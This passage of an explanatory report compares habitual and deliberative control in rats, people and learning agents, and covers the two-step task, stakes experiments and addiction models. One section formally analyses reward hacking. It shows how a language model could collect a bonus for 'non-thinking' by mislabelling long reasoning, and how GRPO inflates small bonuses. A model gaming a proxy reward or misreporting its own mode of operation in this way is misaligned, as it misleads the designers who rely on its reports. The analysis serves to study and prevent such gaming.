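# Steering learning agents between habit and deliberation, and how they game the reward for switching

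## Habitual and deliberative control, and what reward gaming means

People and animals act partly from habit and partly from deliberation. A driver who has just moved house can work out a new route home, but may take the turning to the old address while busy talking to a passenger. Drummond and Niv use a case like this in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning* to introduce these two ways of choosing, which psychologists and computer scientists have both studied at length. Deliberation takes more time and effort than habit, but it adapts at once when circumstances change, while habit adapts slowly.

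Designers of learning software face the same trade-off. Clinicians, experimenters and engineers have all tried to move an agent from one way of choosing to the other, often by rewarding the switch. But an agent that learns from reward learns whatever brings the reward, so if it can get the reward without changing how it decides, it may well do so.

### Two ways to value an action

This report uses terms from reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from reward. An agent is anything that makes choices, such as a rat, a person or a program. At each step the agent is in some state (beside a lever, say) and takes an action (pressing it). The environment then gives the agent a new state and a reward, which is a number and can be negative. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action, or the probability of each action, in each state. Later rewards usually count for less, so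 theorists multiply them by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards, and the value of an action in a state is the return the agent can expect after taking it there.

Under model-free control, the agent stores a value for each action and picks the action with the highest one. It never predicts what the action will lead to. After each action it corrects the value it used:

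Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here Q(s, a) is the stored value of action a in state s, r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and V(s′) is the value of the best action available there. The term in brackets is the reward prediction error, the difference between a new estimate of the action's value, based on r and V(s′), and the stored value. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how far the stored value moves towards the new estimate.

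Under model-based control, the agent has a model of its environment: the probability P(s′ | s, a) that an action leads to each possible next state, and the reward R that comes with it. It works out the value when it needs it:

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ]

The sum runs over all the next states. V(s′) comes from the same calculation one step ahead, so the work grows quickly with the number of steps and branches. Real planners therefore stop the calculation early. In Drummond and Niv's example, a chess player looks a few moves ahead and then relies on a stored sense of which positions are good, so both methods can contribute to a single decision.

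Suppose that pressing a lever produces a food pellet four times in five, eating the pellet on the next step is worth 10, resting instead of pressing is worth 1, and γ is 0.9. A model-based agent calculates the value of pressing as 0.8 × 0.9 × 10 = 7.2, since an empty tray adds nothing. A model-free agent that has pressed the lever for weeks will have a stored value near 7.2 too, so both agents press rather than rest.

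Now an experimenter feeds each agent pellets away from the lever and makes it ill, so that a pellet is worth 0. The model-based agent recalculates the value of pressing, gets 0, and rests, without having to press the lever again. The model-free agent has also learned that pellets are bad, but its stored value for pressing is still 7.2, because that value is a single total with no record of how much came from food. Only more pressing can change it. With α at 0.1, the first press lowers the value to 6.48 and the second to 5.83, and the value takes nineteen presses to fall below 1, the value of resting.

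### The outcome devaluation test

Psychologists make this comparison in real animals using a test called outcome devaluation. In the version that Drummond and Niv describe, rats first learn to press a lever for food. The experimenters then let them eat the food and inject them with lithium chloride, which makes them feel ill. Finally, they return the rats to the lever and count the presses without delivering any food, so the rats cannot learn at this stage that the lever now brings unpleasant food. Pressing fades without food anyway, so experimenters need a comparison with food that kept its value. Rats with moderate training, about four daily sessions, press much less after the food is devalued, while rats with extensive training, about fifteen sessions, keep pressing.

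Brain lesions can reverse either result. Extensively trained rats become sensitive to devaluation again after damage to the dorsolateral striatum, and moderately trained rats lose that sensitivity after damage to the prelimbic cortex. Control can also switch between habit and deliberation within a sequence of actions. Bernard Balleine and colleagues trained hungry rats to press a lever and then pull a chain for food, and tested them when they were full. The rats kept pressing the lever but pulled the chain much less.

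Nathaniel Daw and colleagues drew on results like these to propose that habit is model-free control and goal-directed behaviour is model-based control. They also proposed a rule for arbitration, the process that determines which mode controls a decision. Each system estimates a value and the uncertainty of that estimate, and the brain uses the more certain one. Experience reduces the model-free system's uncertainty, while every extra step of simulation increases the model-based system's uncertainty. This would explain why the chain, one step from the food, stayed under deliberate control when the lever did not.

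In people the devaluation test is harder to read. An early experiment found more habitual responding after three days of training than after one, but three later studies failed to replicate it, and some of their authors concluded that a single day had already been enough to form habits. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected the devaluation instead. Those studies let participants eat one food until they were tired of it, and a participant who is full may still want snacks for later. So they used money, and made one outcome turn into a loss. Among 107 students the amount of training made no difference, most adjusted their responses, and the habit-like behaviour that remained went with a devaluation that had not worked or that the participant had misunderstood. This is a real weakness of the test. Someone who keeps pressing may be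 pursuing a goal that the experimenter thought was gone. (Many human studies avoid the problem with the two-step task, which infers the mode from how people react to rewards that arrive by an unlikely route.)

### Do habits need stored values?

The pairing of habit with model-free control is disputed. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, return to an older view in which a stimulus triggers a habit directly, without any evaluation of what will follow. On their account, each action strengthens the tendency to repeat it, whatever the outcome. Like a model-free habit, such a habit survives devaluation, so the classic test cannot distinguish the two accounts.

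Miller, Ludvig and colleagues, in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, describe a simulation in which action A is rewarded half the time and action B never is, until the two swap after 1,000 trials. The part of the agent that computes values soon assigns B the higher value. The habit part keeps strengthening A for as long as the agent keeps choosing A, and it shifts to B only after the agent has been choosing B fairly consistently, long after the swap. The habit part strengthens an action whether habit or deliberation produced it, so repeated deliberate choices turn into habits. This scheme classes both model-free and model-based learning as goal-directed, because both compute values.

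Recent work on people mostly favours repetition as the source of habits. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, reanalysed seven datasets with 594 participants, most of them from a task in which people learn which of three responses goes with each picture. Participants avoided errors they had already made when there were two or three pictures, but in most of the datasets they hardly did so when there were six. The best-fitting model combined a fast, forgetful working memory with a slow process that strengthened every response equally, whether it was right or wrong. The slow process does no better than chance on its own, but when working memory guides enough of the choices, it starts repeating good ones, and the combination looks much like ordinary reinforcement learning.

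Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, varied how often participants made a choice independently of its reward. Making a choice more often strengthened the habit, which was largely unrelated to value-based measures of habit. Wagner, Frölich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, had 60 people follow a repeating sequence of key presses, with 600 milliseconds for each press. Models in which the habit grows with repetition outperformed models with a constant habit strength. Researchers still use value-based accounts, though. *A single reinforcement learning model to unify habit formation and Pavlovian-instrumental interaction*, for example, simulates devaluation tests after 1 to 40 training sessions.

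Which account is right matters to anyone who wants to change a habit by rewarding a different behaviour. If habits are stored values, changing what an action earns can alter the habit directly. If they come from repetition, reward affects them only by changing what the agent does, and the reward has to continue until the agent has repeated the new behaviour enough to make it a habit.

### Thinking and non-thinking modes in language models

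A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Many recent models can either write out a long chain of reasoning before answering (thinking mode) or answer directly (non-thinking mode). The user, the developer or the model itself may choose the mode. Thinking usually helps on hard problems, but it takes more computation because the model has to generate more tokens.

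Calling thinking mode model-based and non-thinking mode model-free is only an analogy. The two agents at the lever run different algorithms, one of which makes no predictions. A language model with two modes runs the same network in both, and the visible difference is how much it writes before answering. The network may plan a direct answer internally without putting the plan into words, and a long chain of reasoning may consist largely of routine steps that earned reward in training.

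Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, draw a similar comparison for simpler agents. A trained model-free agent looks up its action, which they liken to the fast, intuitive "System 1" in Daniel Kahneman's account of human thought. They warn that psychologists dispute the two-system picture, partly because a hard task may need more processing rather than a different kind. They also warn that software with two systems gains no scientific validity from psychology. The idea that harder tasks need more of the same processing seems to fit language models rather well.

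Several attempts to steer these modes use a training method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, and a scoring rule gives each one a reward. The method subtracts the group's average from each reward and, in its original form, divides the result by the spread of the group's rewards. Training then makes above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely.

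### Gates, prices and alternative reinforcers

One way to steer an agent is with a gate, a rule or mechanism that assigns the agent a mode or, in softer versions, a weight for each mode. Bao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents*, built simulated people with a memory of cue-triggered habits, a planner, and an arbiter that weighs the two. The planner's weight is ρ(1 − F), where ρ is the character's standing preference for planning and F rises with stress, depletion and mental load. If ρ is 0.8 and F is 0.5, planning gets a weight of 0.4 and habit gets 0.6. The formula doesn't reward the character for being in either mode, so there is no such reward to game, although an agent that could influence the gate's inputs might still influence the result.

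A designer can let the agent choose its mode but change the reward for that choice. The designer might subtract a penalty for each planning step, or add a fixed bonus whenever a response carries the preferred label. This is a switch reward, and it depends on some measurement of which mode the agent used.

An alternative reinforcer is a different reward, offered to draw the agent away from what it has learned to do. It targets behaviour, so the agent need not deliberate more than before and may just acquire a second habit that competes with the first. The reward again depends on a measurement, this time of what the agent did or refrained from doing.

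### When a proxy reward is hackable

Reward gaming, or reward hacking, means raising the measured reward in a way that fails the purpose the reward was meant to serve. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made the idea exact. Call the reward that the designer really cares about the true reward, and the one that the agent trains on the proxy. Write J(π) for the expected return of policy π. The pair is hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

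J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

In words, some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true one. If no such change exists, the pair is unhackable.

Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room has a true value of 1. If the owner rewards only cleaning the attic, a robot that switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning just the attic raises its proxy reward from 0 to 1 but lowers the true return from 2 to 1, so the proxy is hackable. If the owner rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, no switch between sets of rooms raises the proxy reward while lowering the true return, even though the proxy still omits the kitchen.

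Unhackable proxies are very rare. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent may use any policy, including random ones, and neither reward is constant, then the pair is unhackable only when both rewards rank all policies identically. The argument is easiest to follow for an agent that can pick a policy at random at the start and keep to it. Such an agent can mix the best and worst policies by playing the best with probability λ and the worst otherwise. If a third policy does as well as the λ = 0.4 mix on the proxy and as well as the λ = 0.6 mix on the true reward, then the λ = 0.5 mix beats it on the proxy but loses to it on the true reward, so the pair is hackable. To avoid this, the two values of λ must be equal for every policy. If the agent is limited to a finite set of policies, however, there is always a non-constant unhackable proxy that ranks them differently from the true reward.

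Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a reversal between policies that no training run would reach, and a hackable proxy need not lead to any actual hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines hackability relative to a base policy, such as ordinary human driving in a traffic simulation. A proxy that correlates with the true reward under the base policy is hackable if the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this later definition as less strict than the earlier one.

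Both definitions apply to a bonus for a mode's label. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, long reasoning uses computation worth 0.2, and the designer wants the model to skip the reasoning where it hardly helps. The proxy gives 1 for a correct answer and 0.2 for the label "non-thinking", but does not measure the reasoning itself. The returns on a batch of easy questions might be as follows.

| Policy | Share correct | True return | Proxy return |
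|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly, label "non-thinking" | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Reason at length, label "thinking" | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Reason at length, label "non-thinking" | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.1 |

As long as the label matches the behaviour, only the policies in the top two rows are available, and the bonus ranks them correctly. The bottom row is a mislabelled response, produced by one mode but labelled as the other. Once the model can produce it, switching to it from direct answering raises the proxy return from 1.0 to 1.1 and lowers the true return from 0.8 to 0.7. Whether the mislabelled response counts as hacking under the base-policy definition depends on the base policy. It does if the base policy answers directly, but not if the base policy reasons and labels its responses as reasoning, since the true return is then 0.7 either way. In that second case, the designer still gives a bonus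 without saving any computation.

Even with honest labels, the bonus is not necessarily safe. On harder questions, direct answers might be right 30% of the time and reasoned ones 80%, giving true returns of 0.3 and 0.6. With a bonus of 0.2, reasoning still scores higher on the proxy, at 0.8 to 0.5. With a bonus of 0.6, direct answering scores higher, at 0.9 to 0.8, and the proxy then rewards the model for skipping reasoning on questions where reasoning helps. If the model ends up using a single mode for every question, this is called mode collapse.

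GRPO can undo the obvious remedy, which is to make the bonus small. Suppose the model writes eight correct answers to one question, and four of them carry the label that earns the bonus. Rewards within the group then differ only by the bonus. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, so the four labelled answers score +1 and the others −1, whether the bonus was 0.2 or 0.02.

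## People offered higher stakes to plan

Experimenters can make planning worth more to people and then check whether they plan more. To check, they have to infer many times per person, from ordinary choices, whether that person is planning or acting from habit. Outcome devaluation tests a person only once, but the two-step task gives evidence throughout a session. The experiments below all use a version of the two-step task.

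### The two-step task, trial by trial

Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, gave the task to 17 people for 201 trials each. Their participants chose between Tibetan characters, but later versions use a story about space travel that is easier to follow. In each trial, the participant first chooses between two spaceships. Ship A flies to the red planet on 70% of trips and to the purple planet on the other 30%, and ship B does the opposite. On the planet, the participant picks one of two aliens, who gives them either treasure worth money or nothing. Each of the four aliens has its own chance of giving treasure, which drifts slowly between 25% and 75%, so there is always something to learn. The odds for the ships stay fixed.

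Suppose a participant takes ship A, lands on purple against the odds, and gets treasure. A model-free chooser raises the stored value of ship A, because taking A ended in treasure, and tends to take A again. A model-based chooser raises her estimate of the purple planet and tends to switch to ship B, which usually flies there. If purple had no treasure, the model-free chooser would have switched away from A, and the model-based chooser would have stayed with it, since A usually avoids purple. The two behave alike after a common flight, so only the rare flights distinguish them.

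| Last trial | Model-free chooser | Model-based chooser |
|---|---|---|
| Common flight, treasure | Repeats the ship | Repeats the ship |
| Rare flight, treasure | Repeats the ship | Switches |
| Common flight, nothing | Switches | Switches |
| Rare flight, nothing | Switches | Repeats the ship |

The 17 participants' choices were partly model-free and partly model-based. Treasure made them more likely to repeat their first choice, as in the model-free column, but they were also influenced by the kind of flight, which a purely model-free chooser would ignore. The first effect was reliable in 14 participants and the second in 10.

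### The mixing weight w

To put a number on the balance, Daw and colleagues assumed that each person values a ship by mixing two estimates:

value = w × (model-based value) + (1 − w) × (model-free value)

A purely model-free chooser has a w of 0 and a pure planner has a w of 1. Take the participant who has just found treasure on purple. Say that the best alien on red now looks 40% likely to pay and the best on purple 60%. The model-based value of ship A is then 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46, and that of ship B is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54. Her stored, model-free values are 0.60 for A, which has just paid off, and 0.45 for B. If her w is 0.39, the mixture comes to

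A: 0.39 × 0.46 + 0.61 × 0.60 = 0.55

B: 0.39 × 0.54 + 0.61 × 0.45 = 0.49

and she leans towards A. If her w is 0.8, the values are 0.49 and 0.52 and she leans towards B. She only leans because the model turns the difference in value into a probability. At a typical setting for how consistently people choose, a lead of 0.06 means taking A about 57% of the time.

A fitting program estimates w from each person's choices. It searches for the values of w, a learning rate and several other parameters that together make the whole sequence of choices most probable. The median w for the 17 participants was 0.39.

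### A task that barely paid for planning

Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, simulated participants with every mixture from w = 0 to w = 1. The mixture made practically no difference to how much treasure they collected, whatever their learning rate or consistency, although one would expect the planners to collect more. Akam, Costa and Dayan had reported a similar result the year before.

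Kool and colleagues traced this to five features of the task. The aliens' chances of giving a reward stay within a narrow range, so two aliens differ by only about a sixth on average. Those chances drift so slowly that a model-free learner keeps up. Three flights in ten take the planner to the planet she didn't want. With two aliens on each planet, both planets usually have a decent one. A single win or loss is weak evidence of an alien's chance of giving a reward.

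They then redesigned the task to change all five. Each trial now starts with one of two pairs of ships. In both pairs, one ship always flies to the red planet and the other always to the purple one. Each planet has a single alien, whose reward ranges from −4 to +5 points and drifts quickly. The task no longer has rare flights, so the test for planning is whether a person applies what she learned from one pair of ships to the other. If a flight to red with the first pair earns a high reward, a planner will favour the red-bound ship in either pair, while a model-free chooser has learned only about the ship she took. In simulations, each change on its own did little, but all five together strengthened the link between planning and reward by a factor of about 230.

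Kool and colleagues recruited 406 people online, assigned about half to each version of the task, and analysed data from 381. The median w was 0.27 in the original task and 0.48 in the redesigned one. People with a higher w earned more in the redesigned task (a correlation of 0.55), but the original showed no reliable relation. According to the fitted lines, moving from no planning to full planning added 0.002 points a trial in the original and 0.67 in the redesign. Over 125 trials, at the experiment's rates of pay, that is a quarter of a cent in the original and 42 cents in the redesign.

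So a fairly trivial sum seems to have been enough, if the sum was the cause. Kool and colleagues point out that reliable ships, or the threat of losing points, might prompt people to plan without weighing the gains. Also, w comes from different evidence in each task (rare flights in one, transfer between pairs in the other), so 0.27 and 0.48 are not strictly on the same scale.

### Fivefold stakes

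Kool, Gershman and Cushman (2017), in *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems*, varied the stakes within a single task. A cue at the start of each trial showed whether that trial's treasure would count once or five times, and the order was random. They fitted one w to each person's low-stakes trials and another to the high-stakes trials.

In the redesigned task, with 98 people, w rose when the stakes were high. The supplement to *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems* reports a median w of 0.65 at low stakes and 0.87 at high stakes, from a version of the analysis that let every other parameter differ between stakes too. If those parameters had been held equal, a change in carefulness, for example, might have been mistaken for a change in w.

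The original task served as a control. If a big prize triggers planning by itself, it should do so there too, even though planning gains nothing in that task. Another 100 people played it with the same stakes. Their median w was 0.17 at low stakes and 0.31 at high stakes, but the difference was far from significant (p = 0.63), and the upper quartile fell from 0.83 to 0.66. These participants had not ignored the cue, because people in both tasks more consistently chose the option they valued more when the stakes were high. However, people planned more at high stakes only in the redesigned task.

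A second analysis, which did not fit w, measured how often people returned to a planet that had given more reward than expected. High stakes strengthened the tendency that marks a planner, but the researchers found no change in the model-free tendency, which should have weakened if one mode gains weight only at the other's expense. The analysis could easily have missed that change, however. When the researchers simulated 100 datasets in which planning gained weight at the model-free mode's expense, the analysis detected the change in planning 99 times and the change in model-free choice only 9 times.

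### Weighing the gain against the effort

In a later review, Kool, Cushman and Gershman, in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, set out the account they draw from these results. People plan when the reward they expect it to add exceeds its mental cost. If g is the extra reward from planning on an ordinary trial, k the stakes multiplier and c the cost of the effort in the same units, the rule is:

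plan if k × g > c

Suppose the effort feels like losing 1 point a trial. With the gains from the 2016 experiment, planning in the redesigned task is worth 0.67 points at ordinary stakes, which is too little, and 3.35 at fivefold stakes, which is plenty. In the original task it is worth 0.002 points and then 0.01, and neither comes close. In this example the stakes change the decision in one task only, much as in the data. (The real shift was gradual, since w was already well above 0 at low stakes.)

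There is independent evidence that planning uses up something scarce. In an experiment that the review describes, participants who had to hold two numbers in memory during a trial showed almost no sign of planning. But spare capacity is not all that determines whether people plan, since raising the stakes also affected it.

In 2005, Nathaniel Daw and colleagues proposed a rule that gives control to the more certain system. This rule doesn't predict the stakes effect, and neither does a related rule that favours whichever system has been making smaller prediction errors, because multiplying a reward by five doesn't change how accurate either system is.

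Calculating g in advance to see whether a decision deserves planning is itself demanding, and working out whether that calculation is worth the effort would require another, and so on without end. Kool and colleagues suggest that the brain avoids this by tracking how much reward each mode has brought in the current task and subtracting a constant penalty for planning. People would then learn which mode to use in a model-free way, from past rewards.

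The account has more trouble explaining why people plan in the original task at all. Planning there takes effort and brings no extra reward, so a strict cost-benefit chooser would settle at w = 0. The 2016 paper suggests that people may expect planning to help because it usually does in daily life, or that the long training on where the ships fly may lead them to assume they should use what they learned. Both explanations are plausible, but the account becomes much harder to refute once it can appeal to expected gains instead of actual ones.

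### Protection, punishment and alcohol

The basic effect has held up in a larger sample. *Need for cognition does not account for individual differences in metacontrol* includes a study of 205 people in which w rose on fivefold trials and performance rose with it, from 0.18 to 0.31. Need for cognition, roughly how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, did not explain why some people adjusted to the stakes more than others.

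*Model-based prioritization for acquiring protection* tested whether the kind of outcome matters as well as its size. In three pre-registered studies, participants travelled through a fictional forest and chose which dwelling to visit after seeing the stakes, shown as one or five flames or one or five coins. Two studies compared seeking protection with seeking reward, and the third compared it with avoiding punishment. People gave planning more weight when they were acquiring protection. If that holds generally, a fixed exchange rate between points and effort fails to account for the kind of outcome at stake.

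*Impaired arbitration between reward-related decision-making strategies in Alcohol Users* gave the fivefold version to drinkers and non-drinkers, and reported that the drinkers were worse at matching their use of habit or planning to the stakes. Comparing existing groups can't show whether alcohol impairs this adjustment or people who adjust poorly are more likely to drink. Either way, an incentive to plan may work less well for some of the people clinicians would most want it to help.

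### Practice instead of payment

Planning can also be made worthwhile without raising the stakes. In *When models matter*, Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) changed how often the redesigned task switched between its two pairs of ships. When the same pair keeps coming up, a person can do well by choosing whichever ship last gave a reward. When the pairs alternate, she has to apply what she learned from one pair to the other, which planning lets her do.

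The participants were 140 psychology students, who received course credit but no payment for performance. In a practice phase of 125 trials, one group saw the pairs alternate on 80% of trials and the other saw them repeat on 80%. Nobody told the participants about these rates. Both groups then did another 125 trials with alternation and repetition equally common, and the researchers fitted w to those trials only. Mean w was 0.79 in the alternation group and 0.67 in the repetition group.

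The result is modest and somewhat fragile. The test was one-sided, and a regression on the choices themselves found no difference in planning between the groups, so the evidence comes only from the fitted model. The practice also gave people little to learn from. In simulations of the two environments, the correlation between w and total reward was only 0.17 with frequent alternation and 0.04 with frequent repetition. Because no group had neutral practice, the difference may have arisen because the alternation group learned to plan or because the repetition group learned not to.

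Still, the stakes effect came and went with the cue, whereas the effect of practice usefully carried over into a phase that was identical for both groups. An experimenter who uses stakes to get more planning on a given trial therefore has to offer more on that trial. Held and colleagues suspect from their earlier work on practice that people learn such settings slowly and may find them hard to unlearn. An uninstructed change in the environment might also reach people who respond weakly to explicit offers. Held and colleagues cite Smid and colleagues (2023), who found that children adjusted less to stakes. Studies such as *Neurocognitive basis of model-based decision making and its metacontrol in childhood* make the offer plain by turning blue treasure to gold and showing a red "5" on top.

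In both methods, participants earn points for finding treasure, not for planning, and the experimenter sets up the task so that they find more by planning. The obvious shortcut would be to reward w itself.

### Habits that look like plans

That shortcut can mislead because w describes a pattern of choices, and other processes can produce the same pattern. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) showed that a model-free learner can look like a planner if it has a richer description of its situation, for example one that includes which planet the last flight reached and whether it paid. With four possible situations and two ships, the learner stores eight values. A planet that has just paid is somewhat more likely to pay again, because the aliens' chances drift slowly. Over many trials the learner finds that ship B does better after treasure on purple, and stores a higher value for B in that situation.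 It ends up making the choices in the model-based column of the table above without predicting where a ship will fly. Learning those values takes a lot of experience, so the worry is greatest with well-practised subjects.

In the redesigned task, even an ordinary model-free learner can look a little like a planner. If the red planet has been giving high rewards for a while, the learner will have discovered this separately with each pair of ships and will return to red from either. Kool and colleagues therefore relied on models fitted to the whole history of choices. In the raw choices, participants who had just been rewarded returned to the same planet from the other pair of ships less often than a simulated, purely model-free learner did, even though the fitted model indicated a good deal of planning. The researchers suggest that people forget what they learned about a pair they haven't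 seen for several trials.

Planners can also be mistaken for model-free learners. Feher da Silva and Hare (2020) argue that this may happen when people misunderstand the instructions and plan with a wrong model. Suppose a participant in the original task believes that a ship tends to return to wherever it last went. If ship A takes her to purple and purple pays, she takes A again because she expects it to go back there. If purple pays nothing, she avoids A for the same reason. She is planning on every trial, but her choices match the model-free column exactly.

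Brain imaging has not settled whether a separate model-free learner exists. Daw and colleagues expected signals in the ventral striatum, a region linked to reward learning, to follow model-free values alone. The signals reflected both model-free and model-based values, in proportions close to those in people's choices, which led them to doubt that there is a separate model-free learner. Ding, in a Caltech thesis, scanned many participants and also found both kinds of signal in the striatum, but took this as evidence that the model-free system is real. Held and colleagues respond to the criticism that some "model-free" choices may come from a wrong model by arguing that using a wrong model also takes effort, so even if the criticism is right, their participants still learned which strategy was worth using.

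Suppose an experimenter offered a bonus for a high w. The bonus would reward the choices in the model-based column of the table, which a person could make by following a memorised rule: after treasure, take the ship that usually goes to that planet, and after nothing, take the other one. With enough repetition, the rule would take no more thought than any other habit. Following it in the original task would not reduce her treasure, since all mixtures of habit and planning earn about the same amount. If the purpose of the bonus was to get people to deliberate, this is reward gaming. The experimenter could expose it by announcing that the two ships had swapped routes, because a planner would change her choices at once, while someone following the rule out of habit might not. A participant who planned carefully but with a wrong idea of how the ships work would get no bonus.

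The bonus would also depend partly on chance. When Kool and colleagues simulated 200 participants with known values of w in the redesigned task and then estimated w from their choices, the estimates correlated with the true values at 0.68, so less than half of the variation in the estimates reflected real differences in planning. In the stakes experiments, the same error could mislead the researchers but could not affect the participants' pay, which depended on the treasure.

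## Vouchers for abstinence: an alternative reward against a learned habit

Unlike players of the two-step task, who had no long history with either spaceship, people in treatment for addiction have often spent years repeating a behaviour that the drug still rewards. Some clinics offer them an alternative reinforcer, such as a voucher or a prize, each time a test finds no trace of the drug. Clinicians call this contingency management. Modest payments work rather well while they last, although one influential theory of addiction implies that people should eventually choose the drug over the payment. Researchers disagree about why the payments work.

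### A surge that learning cannot cancel

The neuroscientist David Redish published the theory in 2004. It assumes that short bursts of dopamine carry the reward prediction error, the signal that corrects stored values in model-free learning. An unexpected reward produces a burst. Once an animal has learned to expect the reward, the burst disappears because the stored value no longer needs correcting. Cocaine raises dopamine chemically, so the burst comes even when the user fully expects the dose.

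Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, wrote this into the learning rule. Leaving out delays and later rewards, the error after a dose is:

δ = max(R − V + D, D)

Here R is the drug's ordinary reward, V is the stored value of taking it, and D is the chemical surge. The agent then adds a fraction of the error δ to V. The second D in the formula keeps δ from falling below D, so every dose raises V a little further. Without it, V would stop rising at R + D, where δ would be zero.

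In one of his simulations, Redish set R at 1 and D at 0.025. With a learning rate of 0.1, the stored value reaches 1 after 36 doses, and each later dose adds 0.0025. With an ordinary reward of 1, the stored value would never exceed 1. Redish's agent chooses between two options in proportion to their values. The following table shows how often it chooses the drug when the alternative is worth 2 or 4.

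| Doses so far | Stored value of the drug | Drug's share, alternative worth 2 | Drug's share, alternative worth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 1 | 33% | 20% |
| 436 | 2 | 50% | 33% |
| 1,236 | 4 | 67% | 50% |
| 2,836 | 8 | 80% | 67% |

As long as the agent still takes the drug some of the time and chooses only by stored values, the drug's value will eventually exceed that of any fixed alternative reward. Doubling the alternative only delays this. Redish concluded that vouchers should work best early in the move from casual use to addiction, and that this might explain why they only partly succeed.

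He called the endless growth "highly unlikely" because the brain tends to compensate for repeated doses, so he also simulated an agent for which each dose made dopamine 1% less effective. All values stayed finite, but the agent behaved much as before. That makes sense because the loss applies to the alternative reward too. After 69 doses, the alternative would be worth half as much to the agent, while the stored value of the drug still never falls.

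### What rats did with the predictions

If the drug also causes a burst, trained animals should show two, one at the cue that announces the drug and one at the drug itself. Redish (2021) reports in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* that researchers have since found both in rats, though in different parts of the nucleus accumbens. *Disordered gambling*, a review of gambling as a behavioural addiction, describes the results of tests in humans as less clear.

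The evidence is weaker for the claim that every dose adds value. Marks and colleagues trained rats on two levers that gave equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and lowered the dose on the other. If the claim were right, the remaining lever should have gained value even at the lower dose, but the results didn't fit this.

Another test used an effect called blocking. If a light already predicts a reward, an animal learns little about a tone played with it, because the animal already expects the reward and the prediction error is zero. In the model, the error is never zero with a drug, so the animal should learn about the tone as well. Contrary to this prediction, most rats in an experiment by Jaffe and colleagues showed normal blocking with nicotine. The exceptions were the rats that responded most strongly to nicotine, and even they showed normal blocking with food. The model may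 therefore describe a vulnerable minority fairly well but most drug users badly.

Choice experiments gave similar results. Magalie Lenoir and colleagues found in *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward* (2007) that rats preferred saccharin-sweetened water to intravenous cocaine, although cocaine raises dopamine in the ventral striatum far more than sweet drinks do. Perry and colleagues later found that a subset of rats chose cocaine.

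### A drug fruit in the game of Snake

Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018), in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tried to reproduce Redish's kind of addiction in software. The work followed from their proposal in *A Psychopathological Approach to Safety Engineering in AI and AGI* (2018) to study AI failures as if they were psychological disorders. Its "treatments" include retraining an agent in a controlled setting and altering its reward signal as a psychiatric drug alters brain chemistry.

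They used the video game Snake. A snake moves constantly around a grid, grows by one cell for each seed it eats, and dies if it hits a wall or itself. The researchers added a "drug" fruit that gave k times the reward of a seed but lengthened the snake by u cells, which made it harder to steer. A model-free learner played on an 8-by-8 grid, starting with a snake four cells long.

The drug here is a fruit that gives a large but ordinary reward, which belongs in R. It has no D, the term that makes Redish's model a model of addiction, so once the agent has learned the size of the reward, the error falls to zero and the stored value stops growing.

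Behzadan and colleagues' definition of addiction is also odd. They call an agent addicted if it values eating the fruit above its other options even though doing so leaves it in a worse position. But the value it assigns to eating the fruit already accounts for that worse position, so an agent that accepts it for a large enough immediate payoff is correctly maximising its discounted return. Its choice is a mistake only when judged by the total score, which the researchers did not discount.

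They then derived a condition that guarantees addiction in this sense:

(k − 1)/γ > n² − L₀

Here n is the width of the grid and L₀ is the snake's starting length, so the right-hand side is 64 − 4 = 60. In the experiment meant to satisfy the condition, k was 6 and γ was 0.9, which makes the left-hand side about 5.6. That is less than a tenth of what the condition requires, though the paper counts it as met. k would have to be above 55 to meet it. A second condition requires u to be larger than k, so a single fruit would then lengthen a 4-cell snake to at least 60 cells on a 64-cell board.

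Addiction can occur without a condition that is merely sufficient for it, so the behaviour might have emerged anyway. The researchers compared a fruit that did nothing with two rewarding ones (k = 1.5 with u = 4, and k = 6 with u = 8), repeating each training run 20 times and each test 100 times. Agents trained with a rewarding fruit scored lower. They ate slightly more fruit than seeds, but the difference was not significant. The researchers suggest that these agents may have settled into a balanced, mediocre policy. A snake that grows by eight cells at a time also makes the game harder to learn, which could lower the scores without any addiction. Testing Redish's mechanism would require building the floor D into the learning rule and checking whether agents choose a fixed alternative less often as doses accumulate.

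### How clinics pay for abstinence

Contingency management usually rewards abstinence, but it can also reward other goals, such as attending therapy or taking medication (Flanagan, Jones and colleagues, 2018, *Behavioral Treatments for Alcohol Use Disorder and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder*).

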